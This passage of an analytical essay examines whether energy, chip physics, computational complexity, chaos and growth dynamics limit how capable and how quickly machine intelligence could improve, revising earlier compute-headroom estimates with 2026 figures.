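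Some estimates leave much less room. In an online discussion, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, one participant considered a figure of a million bit erasures per FLOP, though they thought it seemed excessive. That would put the limit only about 30 times above 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The figure is close to what Ho and colleagues' limit implies for 16-bit arithmetic in CMOS, but no law of physics requires a multiplication to erase that many bits.

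Caballo Compute puts the theoretical minimum energy for one multiplication and addition at about 63 femtojoules and the B200's arithmetic units at 70 to 100, which would leave them almost no room for improvement. But its table also lists a newer test chip at 35 femtojoules, so the supposed minimum can apply only to one generation of chips or one kind of arithmetic. Caballo Compute also attributes 50 to 70 percent of the B200's energy use to other parts of the chip, such as memory controllers and links to other chips, where designers have more to gain.

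### More chips

Davidson and colleagues used energy to estimate how many more chips the world could run. Data centres consumed 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and 10 to 20 percent of that went to AI, so AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent. They assumed that this share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times. Multiplying the two increases gives a factor of 300,000, which they rounded down to five orders of magnitude.

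AI has since used up part of the first factor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI companies were running the equivalent of about 12 million H100s at the end of 2025, if chips take two quarters to enter service. At 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the figure for the largest data centre, they would draw about 19 gigawatts, or half a percent of the world's electricity. New capacity doubles every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the total has grown at the same rate, AI's share passed 1 percent during 2026, and the remaining room is closer to a factor of 10 or 20 than 100.

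Increasing the world's energy supply by a factor of 3,000 is near the edge of what is physically possible. The world used about 5 × 10²⁰ joules of energy in 2021, an average of 1.6 × 10¹³ watts. Three thousand times that is more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Today's solar panels convert a fifth to a quarter of the light they receive, so they could not supply that much even if they covered the whole planet. Covering 1 percent of the Earth's surface would be an enormous project and would increase the energy supply perhaps tenfold.

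The last nine orders of magnitude would require collectors around the Sun, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. But collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun could be up to 17 light-minutes apart, so signal delays would prevent a single fast mind from using all the energy at once.

### Better software

Software contributes more than any other source of improvement on Earth, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Davidson and colleagues started by comparing an AI system with a person. They estimated that a human brain uses 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, assuming it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 30 years.

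They chose GPT-6, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, as the AI system. They assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which implied about 10²⁹ FLOP of training. If GPT-6 got as much use out of each operation as a brain does, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. Software as good as the brain's would close this gap.

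They then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain is probably far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. The brain also has to satisfy biological constraints, and it evolved through blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts its training compute at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is the highest estimate in the database, but only about a hundredth of what Davidson and colleagues assumed. The database has no estimate for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, so a larger training run may exist.

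The estimate for GPT-6 Astra could also be wrong. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer doesn't publish a model's training computation, Epoch AI calculates it from the hardware or from the size of the model and its data, or guesses it from the performance of similar models. The least certain figures could be off by a factor of 31 either way. Even an error that large would leave GPT-6 Astra below 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than a third of the assumed figure.

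The forecast failed because OpenAI abandoned the pattern behind it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. But GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. This was probably because OpenAI was getting better results from the later stages of training but had no time to scale them up before release, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 10²⁹ FLOP in about 2029. That is consistent with Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which estimated that the largest data centres planned for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

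Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with even less computation, under 10²⁶ FLOP each and often far below that, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. These models included some that were the most capable of their time. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN noted that this figure includes the later stages of training. Another contributor replied that the largest Claude models may have used more, and guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0.

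Putting these numbers into the original calculation reduces the room left for software:

| AI system | Training computation (FLOP) | Gap to a human learner (orders of magnitude) | Total room for software (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, as assumed in 2025 | 10²⁹ | 5 | 9 to 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 7 to 13 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 2 | under 6 to 12 |

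The limit itself hasn't moved, since it doesn't depend on GPT-6. Present models are simply closer to it than Davidson and colleagues expected.

The estimate for humans is uncertain too. Bostrom's range for the brain, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, implies that a lifetime of learning takes between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP. At the upper end, GPT-6 Astra needed only about ten times as much computation as a person. The lifetime figure leaves out the evolution that designed the brain, but the figures for AI models also leave out the experiments that led to their design, since they cover only the final training run.

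It is also unclear how much learning to credit a model with. A person masters one or two specialties in a lifetime, while GPT-6 Astra has some ability in nearly all of them. A thousand human lifetimes of learning add up to 10²⁷ FLOP, about what GPT-6 Astra used in training. If a model had the abilities of a thousand specialists, it would already learn about as efficiently as people do. The only room left for improvement would then be the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain.

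Those 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are mostly guesswork. They come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 study by Davidson and Houlden. One of its authors explained in a comment that the estimates came from interviewing people about how learning could become more efficient than the brain, asking them to guess the size of each gain, and having others review the results. The author called the estimates especially speculative. When readers objected that the range was too narrow, the author agreed that it should be much wider, with more weight on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

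A wider range should also extend downwards. Cannell thinks evolution has already found the best general method of learning. If he is right, the extra gain could be close to zero, and the room for software improvement would be about three orders of magnitude for GPT-6 Astra and less for most Claude models.

Taken literally, the upper end of the range, an improvement of 10 orders of magnitude on the brain, means that the best possible learner could reach human ability with 10¹⁴ FLOP. A single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it would finish the training in a tenth of a second. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and a network with that many connections could use each one only once during training. An improvement of 4 orders of magnitude would mean 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over a day on the same chip, which is much easier to believe. Some methods may save computation only in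 much larger training runs, so the example doesn't refute the higher figure, but it does show how much software would have to improve to reach it.

### The revised totals

The next table uses GPT-6 Astra for software and the wider range of erasures for chips, and it accounts for AI's larger share of electricity. It still assumes that solar power could supply 3,000 times more energy. It uses only the midpoint for software, so the totals are more uncertain than the ranges show.

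| Improvements included | Original estimate (orders of magnitude) | With 2026 figures (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 10 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 13 to 16 |
| All three, on Earth's solar energy | 23 | 17 to 21 |
| All three, on the Sun's whole output | 32 | 26 to 30 |

The revision removes a factor of 100 or more from every total, yet the smallest is still ten billionfold.

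A more cautious calculation leaves out software gains. Ho and colleagues calculated that CMOS chips at their limit could do about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year with all the energy the world used in 2021. That is about 100 million times the computation in GPT-6 Astra's training run. With only 1 percent of that energy, a run could still be more than a million times larger than GPT-6 Astra's. This estimate requires no new kind of chip, no better algorithm and no power from space, so it is much stronger evidence than the total of 32 orders of magnitude for the claim that physics leaves a lot of room above present systems.

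### What more computation buys

More computation does not always produce a more capable model. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, but Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. One could say that Claude had more effective compute for programming because its software was better, but effective compute would then depend on the task, and a single total for all tasks would be less informative than it seems.

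Developers first train a language model to predict text. Researchers can measure its average error, called the pretraining loss, quite precisely, and this error falls as developers use more computation or better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure what the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

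Estimates based on FLOP may miss some of the most important improvements. Bogaart and colleagues report that chips can become much better at running trained models than their raw speed suggests. A model that runs faster, or in more copies, can do more work without having learned anything new. FLOP totals also combine the computation used for training and for running a model as if the two were interchangeable, although nobody knows how far extra computation when running a model can make up for what it never learned.

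## Could the rules of computation, not physics, impose the barrier?

More computation helps more with some problems than with others. If the computation needed to solve a problem doubles each time the problem grows by one unit, then 20 orders of magnitude more computation can handle a problem only 66 units larger. Some problems cannot be solved by any program, whatever hardware it runs on. These limits are mathematical, so no new chip or power source can change them. In principle, they could stop machine intelligence from increasing long before heat or the speed of light did.

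### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. This question, called the halting problem, can be hard even for very short programs. For example, a few lines of code could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Knowing whether this program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

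The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a tester gives the right answer for every program. A programmer could then build a contrary program that reads the text of any program, runs the tester to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When the contrary program is given its own text, it runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and it stops if the tester predicts that it will run forever. The tester is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

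Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but people can still settle particular cases. By 2024 an online collaboration had determined which Turing machines (a very simple kind of computer) with five internal states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running one that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps.

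A related theorem extends the result to almost any question about what a program will do. So no AI system can have a procedure that decides, for every possible successor, whether that successor would be more capable. But it doesn't need one, because it can test candidates or consider only designs it can analyse. Human engineers work under the same restriction, and they have made AI systems much more capable while being able to prove very little about them.

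The theorem applies to people because Turing modelled his machine on a person who follows definite rules with pencil and paper. Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can do more than follow rules, because they can see the truth of statements that a given set of rules can't prove. If he were right, undecidability would limit machines but not people, which could put a barrier at the human level. But his argument assumes that human mathematical reasoning is free of contradictions and that mathematicians can know this. Mathematicians make mistakes, so neither assumption is safe.

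### Problems that take too long

A computer could solve other problems eventually, but only after an absurdly long time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes a hypothetical Meta employee whose boss asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, because 300 people form only 44,850 pairs. But if Facebook has 3 billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

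Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions an efficient method can check. The search for mutual friends is one of many "NP-complete" problems, along with finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. An efficient method for any of them would yield efficient methods for everything in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026.

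Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that no efficient method exists for NP-complete problems. The next table shows what this would mean for a machine that becomes a million times faster.

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest size with 10¹² steps | Largest size with 10¹⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 trillion | 1 million trillion |
| n² | 1 million | 1 billion |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1 million |
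| 2ⁿ | about 40 | about 60 |

In the last row, a million times as much computation raises the size of the largest solvable problem by only half. A brain also works in steps, and takes far fewer of them per second than a chip, so if P ≠ NP, people can't solve every large NP-complete problem either.

Part of the evidence for P ≠ NP is that many people have looked for efficient methods without finding one, as Gasarch notes in Fortnow and Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He is more impressed by the fact that a single success would make every problem in NP easy. Neither reason is a proof, and a similar belief, the "exponential time hypothesis", recently turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula made of three-part clauses, and held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number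 of variables. Fortnow and Gasarch's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, and Anthropic followed with its own.

The discovery had no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The method also gives nothing new for the shortest-tour problem. So a theorem can overturn a supposed limit without making any real problem easier. By the same reasoning, a proof that P ≠ NP would not make any real problem harder, and it would surprise few people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent. He had lowered it from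 97 to 95 percent when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted.

### Would hard problems flatten an intelligence explosion?

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam has argued that the rules of computation would impose a barrier. He noted that the effort needed to solve many real problems grows much faster than their size, and suspected that designing intelligence is one of them. Suppose that designing a mind of level N takes N² units of effort, and that an AI at level 2 can supply 2 units. It could then design only a mind of level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 percent of its own level.

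The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, found this model hard to make sense of because an AI could always copy itself and get a successor that is 100 percent as intelligent. Naam's second, better version defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and models how that ability changes over time if each further gain takes more work. In his charts, almost any difficulty that rose more than proportionally with intelligence prevented a runaway.

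A simple model shows how much this depends on hardware. Suppose the total research needed to reach intelligence level I is I, I², I³ or eᴵ, and the research done each year is proportional to I times the amount of hardware.

| Total research needed to reach level I | Growth of I with fixed hardware | Growth of I if hardware doubles regularly |
|---|---|---|
| I | exponential | faster than exponential |
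| I² | steady, in a straight line | exponential |
| I³ | as the square root of time | exponential, but slower |
| eᴵ | roughly as the logarithm of time | roughly in a straight line |

With fixed hardware, Naam is right that only the first row gives an explosion. But intelligence doesn't level off in any row, and growing hardware changes the result a great deal. Suppose that difficulty rises as I² and that people needed 50 years to build an AI equal to their whole research community. With fixed hardware, the AI would need another 100 years to double its level. If its hardware doubled every nine months, it would need about five years, and the next doubling would take little more than one. (These figures assume that twice the hardware does twice the research, which is generous.)

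Gwern's main objection to Naam is also that the argument assumes a fixed amount of computation, which nobody has to accept. But if the explosion relies on adding computation, it depends on factories and power plants, at least until AI finds ways to do the research with less. The last row of the table is also a serious problem for forecasts of an explosion, because if the difficulty of designing intelligence rises exponentially, even exponential growth in hardware brings only steady progress.

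No one has proved that designing intelligence is exponentially hard, and the history of animals suggests that diminishing returns can still add up to large effects. Gwern gives neuron counts of about 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a person, or 113 times as many. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet the larger brain was enough to let one species reshape the planet.

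### Typical cases, approximate answers and small advantages

Gwern also breaks the argument from hardness into steps. Most tasks that matter are NP-complete or worse, so even the best AI can solve only slightly larger cases than people can. Solving these cases brings slightly larger rewards, which have small effects in the long run. He thinks each step is doubtful or false.

The error in the first step is to treat the worst cases as typical. No known method handles every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, but the cases people meet in practice usually have structure a program can use. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper in which a planning program solved a problem with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, although the table above suggests that a search over true-or-false variables becomes hopeless somewhere between 40 and 60 of them. Others have found the shortest tour of 85,900 points.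 Naam's own example of an intractable problem was predicting how proteins fold, and in 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately.

Approximate answers are also often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by closing the remaining gap, which might take an enormous amount of computation.

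But approximation is not always easy. One NP-complete problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number. Mathematicians later showed that guaranteeing more would be NP-hard if the "unique games conjecture" was true. Fortnow and Gasarch report in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. Some approximations are therefore as hard as exact answers. This applies to the worst cases, though, and programs may do much better on ordinary networks.

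An AI can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that steers badly can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

Finally, small advantages can decide a contest. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 percent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8 percent of the time. Chess and Go are also hard in the sense Naam's argument requires, because the computation needed for perfect play grows explosively with the size of the board. Programs beat every human at both games without playing perfectly.

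This last reply shows that a modest lead in intelligence could have large consequences. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence would rise quickly, because winning a contest is different from speeding up research. A company with slightly better planning may take its rival's customers without planning any better the next year. The points about typical cases and approximation are more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since designing a better AI doesn't require the best possible design or a method that works in every case.

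### Could some physical device do better?

The limits discussed so far apply to ordinary computers, but more powerful kinds may be physically possible. Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) surveyed proposals for solving NP-complete problems quickly, including soap bubbles, folding proteins, quantum computers, analogue computers, black holes and time travel.

The soap-bubble proposal uses two glass plates joined by pegs. When someone dips the plates in soapy water and lifts them out, a film stretches between the pegs and pulls tight. Finding the shortest network that connects a set of points is NP-hard, yet the film seems to do it instantly. Aaronson tried this and found that the film sometimes settled into a network that was not the shortest, because it stops once no small movement would shorten it. Proteins can get stuck in the same way, although evolution has favoured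 those that fold reliably.

A different trick uses relativity. Someone could start a computer on a problem that takes a billion years, travel at nearly the speed of light and return to read the answer after ageing only ten years. Time would have to pass 100 million times more slowly for the traveller than on Earth. The energy needed to reach such a speed grows in proportion to this factor. For a traveller with a mass of 100 kilograms, it is about 9 × 10²⁶ joules, nearly 2 million times the energy the world used in 2021. Each extra variable in the problem doubles the energy needed. The trick would not speed up progress on Earth, where everyone else would still have to wait a billion years.

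Analogue computers store numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages. With unlimited precision they could do an exponential amount of work in a single operation, but noise destroys the extra digits, and the limit on how much information a region can hold also rules out unlimited precision. If a computer took one second for its first step and halved the time for each step after that, it would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds and could solve the halting problem by running any program to the end. This is essentially the accelerating machine in Worley's definition of the Singularity. After about 144 halvings, though, a step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, below which physicists don't expect the ordinary idea of time to make sense.

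Computers could solve NP-complete problems quickly if the laws of physics allowed time travel. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), also by Aaronson, describes a computer that sends its output back in time to become its own input. The program takes a candidate solution, returns it unchanged if it is correct, and otherwise returns the next candidate on the list. For history to be consistent, the output must equal the input, and if the problem has a solution, only a correct one meets this condition. The loop would therefore produce a correct solution with a single check. Aaronson treats this as a reason to doubt that such loops exist. He suggests that physicists might come to regard the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle, much as they regard the impossibility of perpetual motion.

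Quantum computers are the one unusual device on the list that engineers are building. They are faster than any known ordinary method at some tasks, such as factoring large numbers, but their advantage in a blind search has a proven limit. A quantum computer gives every possible answer an "amplitude", and the square of the amplitude is the probability of seeing that answer. In a search through a trillion possibilities, each starts with an amplitude of one millionth. Each step of the best method, which Lov Grover discovered in 1996, adds about two millionths to the amplitude of the right answer. The search therefore takes about 785,000 steps instead of a trillion.

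Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum method can search N possibilities in substantially fewer than √N steps without some clue about where the answer is. For an exhaustive search over n true-or-false variables, quantum search reduces the number of steps from 2ⁿ to about 2^(n/2). With 10¹² steps, a quantum computer could then handle about 80 variables instead of 40, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. The theorem doesn't exclude a quantum method that uses the structure of NP-complete problems, as the quantum factoring method uses the structure of numbers, but nobody has found one that solves them efficiently.

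According to the standard theory, a quantum computer can't solve any problem that an ordinary computer can't also solve, given enough time and memory. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by keeping track of its amplitudes, of which there are 2ⁿ for n quantum bits. With 50 quantum bits there are about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and with 300 there are more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The simulation can therefore be hopelessly slow, but it is possible in principle, so a quantum computer can't solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can solve. In the early 2000s the physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum method for a problem equivalent to the halting problem, and in 2006 Warren Smith responded with three counterexamples.

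A machine that could do any of these things would remove a limit on superintelligence. All the proposals have failed, so the limits remain, but they apply to people too, and machines still have much faster hardware.

### How far ahead can any mind predict?

A superintelligence might reason perfectly and still not know what will happen next month. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, starts at size e and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size L, the forecast lasts for

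T = d × log₂(L/e) days

The length of a forecast depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so each halving of the error adds the same amount of time. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Halving the spacing of the grid on which a computer simulates the atmosphere takes about 16 times as much computation, because there are twice as many points in each of three dimensions and the time steps must be half as long. If this halves the starting error, it adds two days to the forecast. A million times as much computation allows five halvings, which add ten days. Better measurements would also be necessary, because a finer grid doesn't help without data to fill it.

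Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint, in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, would fairly describe this kind of problem, but the true limit may be stricter. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. If he was right, each improvement in detail would extend the forecast by less than the last, and no amount of detail could extend a detailed weather forecast beyond a few weeks.

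In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala considered what limits of this kind mean for superintelligence. He asked how much more capable than people AI could become, and how easily. Drawing on research on human experts, he treated expertise as depending on two abilities, recognizing patterns and mentally simulating what will happen. He concluded that the limits to prediction are very real but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

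The conclusion is reasonable because chaos limits long simulations of unstable systems, which are only part of what intelligence does. A doctor recognizing a disease or an engineer designing a chip doesn't need them. People are also far from the limit in many fields. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the best forecasters in a large tournament predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Both groups were human, so the difference came from better methods and judgment.

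An intelligent agent can also act on the world and correct its course as events unfold. Gwern quotes a remark that Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Von Neumann was too optimistic in hoping to control the weather this way, but the principle works well elsewhere. An aircraft's computer can't predict gusts of wind a minute ahead, but it keeps the aircraft level by responding to each one as it arrives.

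Chaos could still slow AI research where the results of experiments are hard to predict, since researchers would have to run the experiments and wait.

### Is there a most intelligent possible agent?

Whether intelligence has an upper bound depends on how one defines it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formula, the intelligence of an agent π is

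Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. An environment whose program is 10 bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

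By this definition, there is a highest possible average score across all environments, and Hutter had already described the agent that achieves it, AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter used this theory to discuss possible bounds on intelligence and distinguished a rise in intelligence from a rise in speed alone.

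Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program that fits a set of observations would require solving the halting problem. Hutter also designed a computable version, which considers only programs up to a certain length and limits how long each can run. But it has to try every one of them, and there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, so even this version is far beyond any physical machine.

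The theory proves that a ceiling exists under one definition of intelligence, but it gives no way to measure how far below it people are. A maximum score of 1 also doesn't mean that little room is left. A chess player's chance of winning can't exceed 1 either, yet programs that are almost certain to beat any human still differ greatly in strength. The ceiling for an agent with limited time and memory must be below AIXI, but nobody has located it.

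### The theorems of November 2026

AI systems have begun to find new limits on computation. In November 2026, they proved two important conjectures about what computers cannot do efficiently.

The first theorem, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers, called a matrix, into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) arranges the numbers 1 to 9 in a three-by-three grid and gets a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

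The formulas for the determinant and the permanent look almost identical, but the minus signs make the determinant far easier to compute. For a grid with 30 rows, each formula has 30! terms, or about 3 × 10³². Large parts of the determinant cancel, and students learn a shortcut that needs only about 9,000 multiplications. Nothing cancels in the permanent, and the best known methods need roughly a billion steps (2³⁰).

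On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the bound from Anthropic's proof. Any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) of them for a grid with n rows, where c is a constant. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but very slowly. If c is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the bound exceeds n³ only when the grid has more than 134 million rows.

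VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP. A computer can work directly on the bits of a number as well as add and multiply, and an algorithm that does so might still compute the permanent efficiently. The theorem also concerns only exact answers. If none of the numbers in the grid is negative, a method published in 2001 can efficiently approximate the permanent to any desired precision. No important step in building AI systems depends on computing large permanents exactly, so the theorem gives no reason to expect slower progress.

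The second result concerns quantum computers. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about yes-or-no questions on long strings of random bits. It implied that on most such strings a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that it found the proof with its own research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model.

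The argument starts by writing the quantum computer's probability of answering yes as a polynomial in the bits of the data. If the computer reads the data T times, the polynomial has degree at most 2T. By the new theorem, unless the polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can read that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives the guaranteed influence as about 1/d⁶ for a polynomial of degree d. For 100 quantum reads, d can be 200, so the most influential bit might have an influence of only one part in 64 trillion. The theorem therefore allows large quantum speedups, as long as they are not exponential.

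Aaronson said the result excludes only a kind of speedup that most experts already doubted, in reply to some people who took it to mean that quantum computers are useless. It doesn't affect factoring, which depends on a repeating pattern in the data, or simulating chemistry and physics. Researchers had also shown in 2022 that exponential speedups on random data are possible when the task is to find something rather than to answer yes or no. AI developers train their models on ordinary chips, so the theorem doesn't slow them down.

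A third theorem, from the day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, is more relevant to AI systems because it concerns matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in training and running a neural network. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, or a trillion when n is 10,000. In October OpenAI published a method in which the number of steps grows roughly as n^2.25. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI then proved that at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions are necessary, or 500 million when n is 10,000.

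For matrices of this size, better multiplication could therefore reduce the work by at most a factor of 2,000. The bound applies to exact methods built from ordinary arithmetic, and nobody has proved it for methods that work directly on bits. Developers may never get close to a saving of 2,000, because methods with a low exponent can have so much overhead that they are slower in practice. But most of the software improvement that Davidson and colleagues thought possible would come from learning more with less computation. That would reduce the number of matrix multiplications a model needs, which the theorem does not limit.

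## Could physics limit the speed of improvement before it limits the level?

Even if the ceiling on machine intelligence is very high, reaching it takes many rounds of improvement, and each round takes time. Forecasts of an explosion usually assume that the rounds get shorter. In the simplest version, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They run on those computers themselves, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The total time is

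2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and computers are infinitely fast at the end of it.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, introduced the idea with a slightly more complicated model. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Spending money at a rate R adds machines to the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate:

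dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

The constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays the same size. Together the equations give

dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

Because of the c² term, a large community grows about four times as fast once it has doubled in size, and c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.6 years away if a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1). He put it 11.1 years away with a tenth of that spending, and 21.5 years away with a hundredth.

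He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as one approaches them, and he expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Ord also doubts that anyone who works on such models expects a real infinity. In the four-year series, the twentieth doubling takes two minutes and completes a millionfold gain about two minutes before the four years are up. Nobody can design, manufacture and install new chips that quickly. The rounds become impossibly short well before chips reach the Landauer limit, which Davidson and colleagues put about six orders of magnitude above present technology.

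Yudkowsky used the four-year argument on the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, objected that computer power is not the same as intelligence, and asked for a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two years of the researchers' own subjective time. The request was reasonable, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast still has to wait just as long for a factory to make a chip. Leitl (1996) disputed even the starting rate, because he thought hardware progress was already levelling off and would later stall at the limits of photolithography, the printing of circuits with light. Chipmakers have kept extending photolithography in the three decades since.

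### Smooth growth

Ord's paper of August 2026 starts from an equation that economists often use for feedback of this kind. If A is the capability of AI, then

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k sets the initial speed and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. The next table assumes that A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year (k = 0.1).

| r | Shape of growth | Time to grow a millionfold | Time to infinity |
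|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight line | 10 million years | never |
| ½ | as the square of time | 20,000 years | never |
| 1 | exponential | 138 years | never |
| 1.1 | faster than exponential | 75 years | 100 years |
| 2 | faster than exponential | 10 years | 10 years |

In the last row, the millionfold gain comes about five minutes before infinity.

Recent models of AI research calculate r from two quantities, λ and β. λ is how much extra progress extra researchers bring, which is at most 1 and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If software that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β.

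With this equation, any growth faster than exponential goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that this is a quirk of the equation. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A eventually outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date.

### Growth in rounds

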